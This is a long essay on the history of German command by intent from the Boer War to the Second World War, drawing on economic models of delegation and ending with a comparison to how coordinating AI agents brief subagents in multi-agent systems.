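British infantry made frontal attacks early in the Boer War and suffered some painful defeats. The British press said this happened because the army had followed German methods. Die Grenzboten rejected the charge, but admitted that many German training grounds had staged attacks that did not take modern rifles seriously enough. *Infantry Doctrine-5*, from the same web history, reports a blunter assessment by a German critic named Lindenau, who pointed out that the British formations would have complied perfectly with German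 manuals and resembled what German troops did on most manoeuvres.

German units began to try "Boer tactics". They sent thin lines of riflemen forward, several hundred metres apart. When the first line could go no further without heavy losses, it lay down and waited for the others to join it, until there were enough rifles for effective fire. But the first line had to hold out for a long time against many more rifles than it had. Other units tried crossing dangerous ground at night, or crawling. The regulation of 1888 permitted all of this, and even told officers to give up the normal forms when the fighting required it.

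The Russo-Japanese War of 1904-05 influenced German officers more, because its conditions were closer to those of a European war. The Japanese said that they had based their training on the principles of the German regulation, and their attacks had succeeded. The war also showed how much depended on the most junior leaders. A platoon facing a cornfield might have to act quite differently from the next platoon, which faced a field of beet. Even within one platoon, a furrow or a heap of stones could make different behaviour sensible for different men, and no regiment could issue an order that allowed for such differences.

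*Die Grenzboten*, a patriotic magazine, took Japan's victory as proof that the German regulation was right. The case for attacking was weaker than the magazine claimed. *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes* argues that the new weapons had strengthened the defence, as Moltke had already thought in 1861. European planners kept favouring attack largely because they feared that a long war might exhaust their societies and end in revolution. The case for leaving decisions to junior leaders applied to defence too, since a defender also has to position his men to suit the terrain.

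### The regulation of 1906

The new *Exerzierreglement für die Infanterie* (1906), dated 29 May, kept the principles of 1888 and extended them.

| | 1888 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Main form of fighting | The swarm of skirmishers | The same, with much more time for training in open order |
| Close-order drill | Up to the level of the brigade | Normally ends with the company |
| Procedure for the attack | Principles only, and a ban on any further scheme | The ban repeated, with fuller guidance on different kinds of battle |
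| Independence | Leaders choose the form, down to platoons and groups | All training must work towards the independence of leaders and of each rifleman |
| Experience behind it | The war of 1870, and firing ranges | The Boer and Russo-Japanese wars |

The regulation's opening sentence offered "rules" for training but only "viewpoints" for combat. A battalion commander was now to lead through orders to his company commanders, and could command the whole battalion directly only in exceptional cases. The regulation called for "thinking leaders, trained to independence, and riflemen who act for themselves", who would still want to win after their officers had fallen. Leistenschneider considers the argument over Auftragstaktik settled from this point on, at least in doctrine.

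Other paragraphs worked against this independence. One called giving up close order an evil. Another required every part of an attacking force to feel a constant urge forward and to try to outdo its neighbour, and a third allowed the infantry only one thought: "Forward at the enemy, cost what it may!" A captain who took these seriously would be slow to choose a careful approach, even if the ground favoured one. Leistenschneider thinks the detailed instructions on the attack gave trainers firm guidance without limiting an officer's choice of means. *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes* disagrees, because some of the instructions told officers how to fight as well as what to achieve.

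### Drill and education

An Austrian officer published a pamphlet called "Drill or Education", which asked whether armies should replace drill with more individual training. Die Grenzboten relates that Emperor William I crossed out "or" on the title page and wrote "and". His correction makes some sense as an answer to Scherff, because a soldier can learn to load and take cover by habit and still think for himself about where to go next.

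In practice, drill took up most of the training of ordinary soldiers and non-commissioned officers. *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes* doubts that the ideal of independence reached anyone below the officers. One political reason was that officers did not want to encourage recruits to decide things for themselves. A growing share of the recruits were industrial workers, and the army saw itself as the guarantor of the existing order and planned for a civil war against the socialists.

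Officers also wanted to be visible to their men. When the army introduced field-grey uniforms, officers kept conspicuous badges, although British experience in South Africa had shown that these drew enemy fire. They believed that a visible leader inspired his men, and he could also watch them. An American observer had already written in 1893 that the Germans would rather lose men than the officer's control over them.

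The same reluctance appeared in manoeuvres. According to *Infantry Doctrine-4*, units as large as a division tended to attack in mass in the exercises of 1891 and again from 1895 to 1897, despite the regulation. As late as September 1913, a newspaper photograph showed German infantry advancing in dense lines.

Stachelbeck's study helps explain how this could go on for 25 years. He treats a regulation as the army's store of tactical knowledge that has an effect only when officers learn it and pass it on. They learned it at the war schools and the war academy, on staff rides, and in exercises with their regiments. The model officer of the time combined old and new ideals of character, professional knowledge, practical skill and general education. If each officer brought his own mixture of these to his company, the same regulation could produce very different companies.

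The surviving records also limit what anyone can say about everyday practice before 1914. A British air raid in April 1945 destroyed much of the Prussian army's archive at Potsdam, so Stachelbeck supplements what is left with the files of the Württemberg and Bavarian armies.

The German army in the west lost 12.4 per cent of its men in August 1914 and 16.8 per cent in September, against a monthly average of 3.5 per cent for the war up to July 1918. These losses suggest that the army had absorbed the urge to advance more fully than the freedom to choose a way that would lose fewer men. But attacks on that scale would have caused heavy losses under any system of command, and the figures cover the whole western army, including troops who never saw a captain make such a choice.

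### Sigg's check of later practice

Accounts of the First World War disagree about how much command by intent mattered. *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes* gives it a small but growing role in the first two years, and an important place in the regulations that the high command issued after August 1916. Stahel cites a recent study suggesting that trench warfare reduced its use from 1917. They may both be right, since an army can emphasise a principle more in its manuals while its units practise it less.

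The historian Marco Sigg looked for command by intent in practice in three divisions fighting on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, and found very little independent action by junior commanders. Ångström names the divisions as the 385th, the 10th and Grossdeutschland.

Stahel reports two main reasons for the juniors' caution. First, communications had improved. A battalion commander with a radio could learn within minutes that a company was in trouble and tell its captain what to do, whereas the order cycle before Königgrätz had lasted nine or ten hours. Second, German commanders led from the front. A colonel near the fighting can see much of what the captain sees, so the captain has less reason to decide alone.

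Some German officers had foreseen this between the wars. They argued in military journals that radio was removing the friction between levels of command, so subordinates needed less independence. They asked whether the problem that Auftragstaktik had solved still existed.

The 1944 document that put departures from orders at 5 per cent came from the head of training for the reserve army. The figure was a rule of thumb for instructors, not based on a count of orders, but it shows that an army famous for initiative was teaching its officers that departures should be rare. Ångström, describing Sigg's study, calls independent action an emergency solution. An officer used it to seize a fleeting chance when he could not reach his superior, or when he had good grounds to think he was acting as his superior would wish. The army normally led its battles in a planned and hierarchical way.

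Superiors could also quickly reach the senior generals who went beyond their orders by radio, so radio cannot fully explain their juniors' caution. Sigg blames the generals' conduct on ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher authority and a habit of overrating what an attack could achieve. He suspects that a "cavalry" or "tank mentality" was behind it. Stahel, who has studied four panzer generals, thinks the whole army was aggressive to varying degrees.

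Sigg studied only three divisions on one front, and they spent most of the period defending. Troops who hold a fixed line can lay telephone cables and plan for likely attacks, and they get fewer sudden opportunities than troops in pursuit. His result is therefore weak evidence of how captains behaved in a fast advance such as the one through France in 1940, and weaker evidence of how they behaved in the companies of 1870 or 1914, which had no radio.

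## Which pressures explain the change

Slow messages were probably one reason for command by intent if German captains acted less independently once their colonels had radios. They cannot be the only reason, because the regulation of 1888 also let lieutenants make choices when their captains were only a short run away. Four other pressures acted on the Prussian army during the century: armies grew, battles were unpredictable, firearms became deadlier, and court politics put princes in command.

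For each case, the table gives a rough rating of how far each pressure explains what commanders did or what the army wrote down. "Against" means the pressure worked against command by intent.

| Case | Army size | Slow messages | Unpredictable battle | Firepower | Court politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat of 1806 | Some | Some | Some | None | Against |
| Reforms and wars, 1807–1815 | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | None |
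| Order of 1858 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Bohemia, 1866 | Strong | Strong | Strong | None | Some |
| Instructions of 1869 | Strong | Some | Strong | None | Some |
| Battles of August 1870 | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong for companies | Some |
| Regulations of 1888 and 1906 | None | Some | Strong | Strong | Against |

### Where each pressure mattered

Army size mattered mainly because it spread the troops out. In 1866 the railways left the Prussians on a 276-mile front, and no single district could have fed them all for long. A larger army also has more units for its commander to instruct. But army size does not explain the freedom of captains and lieutenants, because a company had about 250 men in both 1847 and 1914.

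Distance slowed messages, most clearly on the night before Königgrätz and at Vionville, where no order from the king could have reached Alvensleben in time. *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes* attributes the general staff's practice to this problem. The commander-in-chief was more and more often far away, and officers who waited for his decision missed chances or ran into danger.

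Unpredictability is the only pressure rated strong in every case from 1866 onwards. Slow messages do harm only if the situation changes while they travel. Moltke's railway timetables worked for three weeks because the situation was stable, but once the armies had met the enemy, orders went out of date within hours.

Firepower had different effects at different times. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, point out that early firearms centralised control. Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus, who reformed the Dutch and Swedish armies around 1600 and after, trained their men to act uniformly so that they could fire in mass. This training also gave the two commanders more control over their formations in battle. Massed fire was useful because muskets were inaccurate and slow to load.

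By 1870 German field guns could hit French troops with shells at 3,800 metres and with shrapnel at 2,200. A column in formation moves only as fast as its slowest man, so it spends longer under such fire than men who run separately. Firepower therefore favoured command by intent only once it was deadly enough to break up the formations that officers had controlled by voice. Firepower explains much of the regulation of 1888 but very little of Moltke's Instructions, because he wrote them for generals.

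Court politics affected how Moltke wrote to the princes, but it did not consistently encourage delegation. In 1806 the king's presence at headquarters made it harder for anyone to make decisions, and in 1888 the emperor's foreword gave more weight to drill and parades than to combat.

None of the five pressures explains the 1858 order, at least the part that survives in translation. William may have had a future war in mind, but he was writing about peacetime training, so an army can evidently start loosening control before a battle forces it to.

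### More information, or less need for it

Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* offers a way to connect these pressures. It argues that an organisation with less information than its task requires can respond in two ways. It can increase its capacity to process information, or it can redesign itself or the task so that it needs less. Van Creveld wrote that "no others are conceivable", and that an organisation that does neither will perform worse. The passage opens *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the US Marine Corps's 1996 manual on command.

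The Marine Corps chapter links these choices to the two methods of command. Detailed command is meant to reduce uncertainty by having senior commanders collect and process more information. Command by intent reduces how much certainty they need. It relies on what the chapter calls implicit communication, in which people who think alike understand each other with few words. Relying on implicit communication also avoids some errors, because a report is delayed and becomes less accurate at each headquarters it passes through.

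The Prussians gave the king's headquarters more information, and more people to handle it, by building a trained staff, laying telegraph lines to the frontier and sending young officers forward to observe. They also reduced what headquarters had to know. A general whose corps had its own artillery did not have to ask a distant superior for guns, and after 1888 a colonel with a reserve battalion did not have to borrow troops from another regiment.

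Better technology alone often fails to improve command. Van Creveld concludes that armies have usually improved their command more by working around the limits of their technology than by acquiring better technology. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* reports that American staffs in the Vietnam War needed 24 hours to produce an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions. In the Gulf War of 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999, they needed 72 to 96 hours, despite far better communications and computers. The campaigns differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that technology slowed the staffs. But the article also finds that staffs in scripted exercises need more time and effort to pick out the information that matters.

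The telegraph at first served only the highest level of command, according to HistoryNet. In June 1864, two years before Königgrätz, the Union's Army of the Potomac ran wires down to its corps headquarters at Cold Harbor in Virginia. So the Prussians could have known that an army could connect its corps by wire, at least while it stayed in one place. But their own armies were marching through Bohemia, and on the decisive night they depended on riders.

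An army short of information does not always have to delegate. Hill and Niemi point out that a commander can also slow the enemy down. The Roman general Fabius did this by avoiding decisive battles with Hannibal and drawing out the campaign. This still fits van Creveld's scheme, because a slower war is a different task that requires less information per day.

### A simple model of when to delegate

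A small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how the pressures combine. Nobody has measured these quantities for the Prussian army.

Suppose a general wants each unit at its best place along a line, and that place shifts at random as the enemy moves. The expected squared distance of the shift is s per hour, and because the shifts are independent, these amounts add up. An order fits the situation in the last report, so if the order cycle takes T hours, the order arrives with an expected squared error of s × T.

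The unit's own commander can see the best place as it is now. But his aim differs from his superior's, which puts him off by a distance b. He also cannot see what his neighbours are doing, which adds random errors with an average of zero and a variance of v. His expected squared error is b² + v. The general should therefore delegate when

b² + v < s × T.

If s is 1 and b² + v is 4, with distances in kilometres, a subordinate left to himself will typically be about two kilometres off. An order from the general will be equally far off after four hours, and further off after that.

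Suppose the general has twelve units. Reports and orders together spend two hours on the road, and he needs half an hour to deal with each unit in turn. The last unit waits two hours for transmission and six for the general to work through all twelve units, so T is 8 hours. The table shows how T changes if he speeds up one part of the process or both.

| Transmission | Handling per unit | T for the last unit | Units that do better by deciding for themselves |
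|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.5 hours | 8 hours | The last eight |
| Instant | 0.5 hours | 6 hours | The last four |
| 2 hours | 0.1 hours | 3.2 hours | None |
| Instant | 0.1 hours | 1.2 hours | None |

Even if messages were instant, delegating to the last unit would still work better, because that unit would have to wait while the general dealt with the other eleven. But the average unit would wait only 3.25 hours, so a general who had to use one method for all twelve would do better to command them himself. Faster handling makes a bigger difference here, because it justifies central command even with slow messengers.

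Königgrätz shows why both parts matter. Riders took six of the nine or ten hours between the scouts' reports and the order's arrival at the Crown Prince's headquarters. Even with a working telegraph line, Friedrich Karl, Moltke and the king would have taken three or four hours to deal with the news. Moltke had only two army commanders to instruct. If he had tried to write orders for every division, his headquarters would have caused more of the delay than the riders.

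Each of the five pressures has a place in the model:

- A larger army has more units waiting for attention, and usually longer roads between them.
- Slow messages lengthen T.
- Unpredictable battle increases s. For the railway timetables s was close to zero.
- Deadlier firearms break units into smaller groups, so there are more of them to direct, and each group's situation changes faster.
- Court politics can increase b, because a prince may have ambitions of his own.

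The last effect fits poorly with the political explanation of Moltke's method. A larger b is a reason to command the princes more tightly. Moltke lacked the authority to do that, so he could only give his reasons and hope that they would reduce b. Court politics therefore helps explain why he wrote as he did, but it does not show that delegating to princes was a good idea.

The model is too favourable to subordinates. It assumes the man on the spot sees his situation correctly, but Kameke, Alvensleben and Steinmetz all misjudged the French in front of them. Hill and Niemi add that most officers are neither brilliant nor foolish, and that equally free officers will come to different conclusions. Both objections require adding something to b² + v. The model also leaves out disasters, such as the loss of a whole corps, that no number of small improvements elsewhere could offset.

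### What economists add

Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a superior prefers to delegate to a better-informed subordinate as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. In the model above, b is the conflict and s × T is the uncertainty.

The uncertainty has a different source in Dessein's model. The superior could receive a report at once, but a subordinate with different aims will not report everything he knows. Foerster and Habermacher describe a choice between losing information and losing control. A superior who decides for himself has to work from vague reports, while one who delegates gets the subordinate's preferred decision, based on full knowledge. A faster telegraph would not solve this problem, and Steinmetz, who hid the location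 of his headquarters in August 1870, would have been just as hard to supervise by wire.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. One likely reason is that a subordinate who needs approval will propose what he can get approved, which may not be what he thinks best. Moltke's directive from Buzancy in August 1870 came close to giving up the veto, because the princes had to send him copies of their orders but did not need his consent.

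Neighbours also have to fit their actions together, which the simple model reduces to the single number v. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, examined this in a company with two divisions. Each division loses money if its decision does not suit its local conditions, and also if the two decisions do not match. The first division's loss is

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

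where θ₁ is what its local conditions call for, d₁ and d₂ are the two divisions' decisions, and δ is the importance of coordination. Each manager knows only his own conditions. He gives his own division's profit a weight of λ and the other's a weight of 1 − λ, so a λ of one half means he cares equally about both. The managers can either talk to each other and then decide separately, or report to a headquarters that decides for both. Nobody can check what they say.

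Alonso and colleagues show that even when coordination matters a great deal, it is often better not to have headquarters decide, because managers distort their reports to it. Each manager expects headquarters to compromise between the divisions, so he exaggerates his own needs to pull the compromise his way. The more important coordination becomes, the more headquarters compromises and the more he exaggerates. When the managers talk to each other instead, a greater need for coordination makes each readier to adjust to the other, which gives both less reason to exaggerate.

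By their formulas, when λ is 0.6 (a mild bias) and δ is 1, the reports leave headquarters with 3.6 per cent of its original uncertainty, measured as variance, about each division's conditions. The managers are left with 6.4 per cent of theirs about each other's conditions. When δ is 10, the figures are 5.0 per cent for headquarters and 5.4 per cent for the managers, so headquarters still learns more but has lost most of its advantage.

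In this model, central control does better only if coordination is important and the managers are strongly biased. If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, the managers do better on their own, however important coordination is. The paper's example is General Motors, whose president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee in 1923 where engineers from different divisions could exchange information, while the division heads kept their authority. Moltke's advice that commanders stay in touch with their neighbours served a similar purpose.

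The night of 2 July 1866 seems to be the exception in which headquarters should step in, because the two Prussian armies urgently needed to act together. Friedrich Karl wrote directly to the Crown Prince's headquarters, as the economists would recommend. Blumenthal refused, clearly putting his own army first, although he also lacked Moltke's view of the whole situation.

But Moltke combined the two arrangements that Alonso and colleagues compare. He decided that the armies would attack the same enemy, the one thing they had to do together, and left the roads and the order of march to the Crown Prince. A directive can centralise the part of a decision that needs coordination and delegate the rest. In the economists' model, messages also arrive instantly. If the managers have no bias, central and separate decisions work equally well, because headquarters receives honest reports at once. With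 an order cycle of nine hours, the managers on the spot would have the advantage.

### Why Austria and France did not follow

If these pressures were enough to produce command by intent, other armies should have developed it too. Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 also had large armies, depended on riders once the fighting began, and faced modern firearms. The Prussian needle-gun put the Austrian infantry under more pressure from firepower than the Prussians faced.

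Benedek dealt with slow messages by keeping his army together. EBSCO describes his line at Königgrätz as four miles long, so a rider could reach most of his generals within half an hour. But he had eight corps, including the Saxons, and five cavalry divisions to instruct, and *The Campaign of Königgrätz*, an 1889 study by the American officer Wagner, lists no army commanders between him and them. If he had spent half an hour instructing each of these thirteen formations, the last would have waited six and a half hours. Moltke had two army commanders to write to and would have finished in an hour at the same pace.

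This difference was partly organisational. Austria could have grouped its corps into armies, but that would have helped only if Benedek had let the army commanders make some decisions and had men who understood his purpose well enough to be trusted with it. Schooling and shared doctrine may have mattered most here, because they reduce both b and v. A general who has worked through the same exercises as his superior is more likely to want the same result and is better able to guess what his neighbour will do.

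Wagner gave much of the credit to the education of ordinary Prussian soldiers. He repeated a report by Baron Stoffel, the French military attaché in Berlin, that Prussian officers found their Austrian prisoners so ignorant that they hardly knew their right hand from their left. The Prussians were boasting after a victory, and Stoffel wanted to alarm his own government. Literacy may have helped when companies broke up into swarms, but it cannot explain why Moltke could send a prince half a page of instructions. The common training of the generals' staff officers was more important for that.

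Mobilisation is a better example from Wagner. Each Prussian corps except the Guards had its own province, and each brigade, regiment and battalion had its own district within that province. Every officer knew his part in advance. Prussia mobilised 490,000 men in fourteen days, while Austria, which had started ten weeks earlier, had not finished by 5 June. Wagner put this down to "thorough decentralization", but the work was also predictable, and the army had planned it in detail. Officers carried out familiar tasks without waiting for Berlin, which is easier than choosing what to do in battle.

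The Austrians lost a war in Italy in 1859 but did not learn to command differently. Battlefield Anomalies' *The Battle of Königgrätz*, a hobby historian's account, argues that they learned little from the defeat and kept outdated tactics and methods of control. But they had only seven years to change before they fought Prussia in 1866. Prussia had not developed a lasting new method of command within seven years of its own defeat in 1806 either, and in 1858 William still had to order his generals to stop interfering.

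The French army, by contrast, had won in Algeria, the Crimea and Italy, so its generals had little reason to doubt their methods. Bazaine had joined as a private, fought in all three wars and become a marshal in 1864 while commanding in Mexico. He was very brave, but before 1870 he had never commanded more than about 21,000 men in a campaign. In August 1870 he took over an army of five corps, and he still expected the emperor to supply the plan.

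That expectation went back to the first Napoleon, who made the great decisions himself and told his marshals what they needed to know. His nephew Napoleon III was ill and had no real plan beyond an advance to Saarbrücken. The orders for the advance of Bazaine's corps were almost the exact reverse of what Moltke's rule required. They were meticulous but left out both the enemy's position and the object of the movement. The Spectator's *Fresh Light on the War of 1870*, which reviewed General Frossard's report on the campaign, found "bewilderment" on the imperial side. Frossard had to explain a battle he had lost, but the reviewer noted that his account rested mainly on orders and telegrams from the time.

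The historian Michael Howard blames Bazaine's failure more on the French military system than on Bazaine, because the system trained him and promoted him to command the army. French staff officers were mostly clerks and administrators, so few people in the army could turn a short directive into good orders for a corps. *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009) describes a wider failure to anticipate what Prussia's military modernisation would mean and to learn from what had already happened. French generals had some freedom in August 1870, if only because nobody was directing them effectively, but they made little use of it because they lacked a common purpose and the habit of helping one another.

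Even a general who would gain from delegating may refuse. Dessein and Holden (2021) review experiments in which people gave up expected earnings to keep control of a decision. If generals resemble these volunteers, many will hold on to decisions that their subordinates could make better. Prussia addressed this reluctance through an order from the regent, followed by decades of argument and new regulations. Battlefield pressure alone would probably not have been enough.

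Tolerance of error addressed subordinates' reluctance to act without orders. An officer who acts alone and loses can't blame his superior, as he could if he had waited for orders. The German army's rule that inaction was worse than a mistake helped to reduce this reluctance. As Stahel describes in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the army also judged officer candidates partly on their boldness and willingness to take responsibility. However, this tolerance also encouraged attacks like Kameke's.

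It is hard to say how far Prussia differed from its enemies in tolerating error. There is good evidence that Prussia rewarded initiative, but much less about how Austria or France treated an officer whose initiative failed. The evidence that shared schooling contributed is stronger, because the French staff clearly lacked it. But schooling alone was not enough, since Prussia had its war academy and general staff throughout the long peace after 1815, and in those years its drill book grew longer and its generals kept interfering.

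The most likely explanation is that the pressures made detailed orders fail in all three armies, and that Prussia had officers who could work from shorter ones. Three armies are too few to prove this, especially since Prussia also had better infantry rifles in 1866 and better artillery in 1870. The combination also didn't work on every Prussian officer, as General von Bonin showed by starting late on the day of Königgrätz.

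## Which pressures act on groups of AI agents

The Prussians gave up detailed orders largely because no headquarters could read, decide and write fast enough for a large army facing an enemy. People who run groups of AI agents have some of the same difficulties. A coordinating agent can receive more reports than it can use, and its task can change while it is reading them. But messages between agents arrive almost instantly, agents do not come under fire, and none is given command because of royal birth.

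### How a coordinating agent instructs others

A coordinating agent divides a job, instructs other agents and combines their results. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 engineering account by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how this works in a tool that answers research questions. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan. It then starts several subagents, often three to five at once, and writes each of them a brief. Each subagent searches the web on its own, judges what it finds, chooses its next search and sends back a condensed report. The lead agent reads the reports, then starts more subagents or finishes the answer.

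The engineers found that a good brief contains an objective, a format for the report, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. The objective corresponds to the result Moltke would have stated. The limits keep subagents from overlapping in their work, as Blume's battalion commander did when he gave each company its own point of attack. Only the guidance on tools and sources concerns the method, and the subagent still picks its own searches. The engineers preferred good rules of thumb to rigid rules because nobody can predict the steps of open-ended research.

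Anthropic has since used a similar arrangement in Claude Science, its software for laboratories. According to the trade magazine R&D World, a coordinating agent starts specialist subagents, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before the user sees the results.

Some military writers have compared this kind of work with mission command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to the Prussian army and ask which of its principles a machine can meet. For several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, is more confident. He is a US Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of agents at home to find underpriced computer hardware. He gives them his intent and expects them to carry on when they can't reach him, a method he says he learned by failing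 at it first. He admits that this is a hobby nobody else checks, so it shows only that one experienced officer finds the method usable.

### The trouble with short orders

Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent write short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Vague instructions led agents to repeat searches, leave gaps and miss information they needed.

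This is evidence against very short orders, but it's weaker evidence against command by intent. "Research the semiconductor shortage" gives a topic without a purpose or a limit. Moltke's rule was to include whatever the subordinate needs and cannot determine for himself, and a subagent can determine very little. The major whom Spohn told to cover the left flank could see the regiment, knew what it was trying to do and had spent years in the same army. A subagent has only its general training, its tools and its brief, so it doesn't know what the user wanted or what the other subagents are doing unless the lead agent tells it.

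An intent-based brief for the same job might run as follows (the wording is invented):

> The user wants to know whether carmakers could run out of chips again. Find out what caused the 2021 shortage and which of those causes remain. Another agent is covering current suppliers. Report each cause with its date and source, on one page.

This is about ten times as long as the original instruction, but it still leaves every search to the subagent. Most of the added words supply things a Prussian officer would have known before opening the order.

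Shared schooling helped Prussian staff officers understand short orders. Agents that run the same model have had identical training, but this may have made the duplication worse, because they are likely to interpret a vague instruction in much the same way and begin with much the same search. Three officers with different habits might have duplicated less work by chance.

The engineers also had to tell the agents how much work to do. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The instructions now tell the lead agent to use one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. These rules are closer to a detailed order, but a superior can reasonably prescribe more where subordinates are known to be weak, and the agents had judged the amount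 of work badly.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, give similar advice in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, based on argument. They want anyone who delegates to an agent to make the intent, roles and boundaries clear. They point to a familiar mistake in human workplaces, where an experienced person leaves things out of a request because they wrongly assume a less experienced person already knows them.

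### Teams and single agents compared

A general could not fight a battle alone, but one AI agent can often do a whole job by itself. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when a team does better. The revised version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set. The nine models were GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it from OpenAI, three Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. They compared five arrangements:

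- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divides the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents talk to one another in rounds of debate.
- A hybrid team has a coordinating agent and some direct messages between the others.

Each arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on total text, so the members of a team had to share the amount a single agent could use alone. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed, rounded, for three of the arrangements.

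| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line computer work | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third studies the firm's operations, and none has to wait for the others. The coordinated team scored 63 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent over the single agent. Decentralised teams did nearly as well, at 61 per cent.

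In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six pieces of diorite in place and crafted the wall. A coordinating agent divided the same job among three others, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft, although only the crafting agent was necessary. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on these tasks, by between 39 and 70 per cent.

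The last two rows of the table are less reliable because the researchers used only 20 tasks for each combination. Their best-supported finding, which draws on all six sets, is that adding agents usually made the result worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. All nine models are now old, and newer ones will pass that mark on more of these sets. A stronger model may therefore need a team less often for the same work, although people will also give it harder work.

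Anthropic reported a much larger advantage for teams. On its internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. But such teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as much. On a separate test of web searching, the amount of text used explained 80 per cent of the variation in results. Part of the gain therefore probably came from using more text. The financial result is better evidence for dividing work, because Kim and colleagues held the amount of text equal.

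Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The researchers also estimated, from the records of each run, how much extra work failures of coordination caused. This factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, who seems to catch some mistakes before they spread. But the factor did not predict success once the researchers had allowed for other differences, such as how efficiently each team worked.

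The experiment varied who exchanged messages with whom, not how much an order prescribed, so it does not test Auftragstaktik directly. In a "centralised" team, a coordinator set tasks and checked results, but the subagents still chose many of their own steps, which is closer to how Moltke's headquarters worked than to a general directing every battalion.

### Size and the context window

A coordinating agent can use only the text that fits in its context window. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the window held 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The system cut off anything beyond that, so the lead agent saved its plan elsewhere to avoid losing it.

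Much larger groups now exist. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the results of a search through DNA databases in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

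Suppose one coordinator with a context window of 200,000 tokens had to read a report from each of the 950 agents. Each report could be at most about 210 tokens, or 150 words, and that would leave no room for the plan. A window five times as large would allow about 750 words per report. A middle layer of 30 coordinators would help more, because each would read reports from only about 32 agents and could allow about 6,000 tokens for each. Prussia put army commanders between Moltke and the corps for much the same reason, and Benedek suffered because he had no such commanders.

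Each layer of coordination loses information, because coordinators have to shorten what they pass up. A single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while a team has to compress that history into messages and loses some of it. Kim and colleagues call this a coordination tax. In their experiments with teams of up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and coordinated teams gained little beyond five.

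They also found that the total number of turns, each a round of reasoning and response, grew much faster than the team. For n agents the average was roughly

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7 that a single agent actually took. For 950 agents it gives about 370,000, or 390 for each agent. The curve was fitted to small teams, so its estimate for a group this large is unreliable, but it suggests why a very large group cannot work by having everyone consult everyone else. A database search avoids most of this problem because agents can search different parts of the data and have little to tell one another until they find something.

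Size therefore affects groups of AI agents as it affected armies, through the amount the coordinator, like the general, has to read. It favours short reports, middle layers of command and tasks that need few messages. How many agents one coordinator can direct will vary with the work. Tomašev and colleagues expect sensitive tasks to justify closer and more expensive supervision than routine ones.

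### Slow messages

Finckenstein needed four hours to carry Moltke's order to the Crown Prince in 1866. An agent's message arrives in a fraction of a second, so nearly all the time in an order cycle is now spent reading, deciding and writing. The effect of this delay depends on how much the other agents do in the meantime.

In an invented example, a coordinator spends 30 seconds on each report from its 20 subagents, and each subagent can act every ten seconds. If all 20 report at once, the last one waits ten minutes for a reply, which is enough time for 60 actions. If the coordinator has to ask a person who takes an hour to answer, the subagent could have taken 360 actions in that hour.

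Faster models would not necessarily reduce the number of actions a subagent can take during this delay. If the coordinator and the subagents all became ten times as fast, the wait would fall to one minute, but the subagent could still take 60 actions in that time. Speed helps when the group has to keep up with something outside it, such as a market or a website that changes every hour. But it makes the human supervisor's position worse, because the subagent could take 3,600 actions in his hour.

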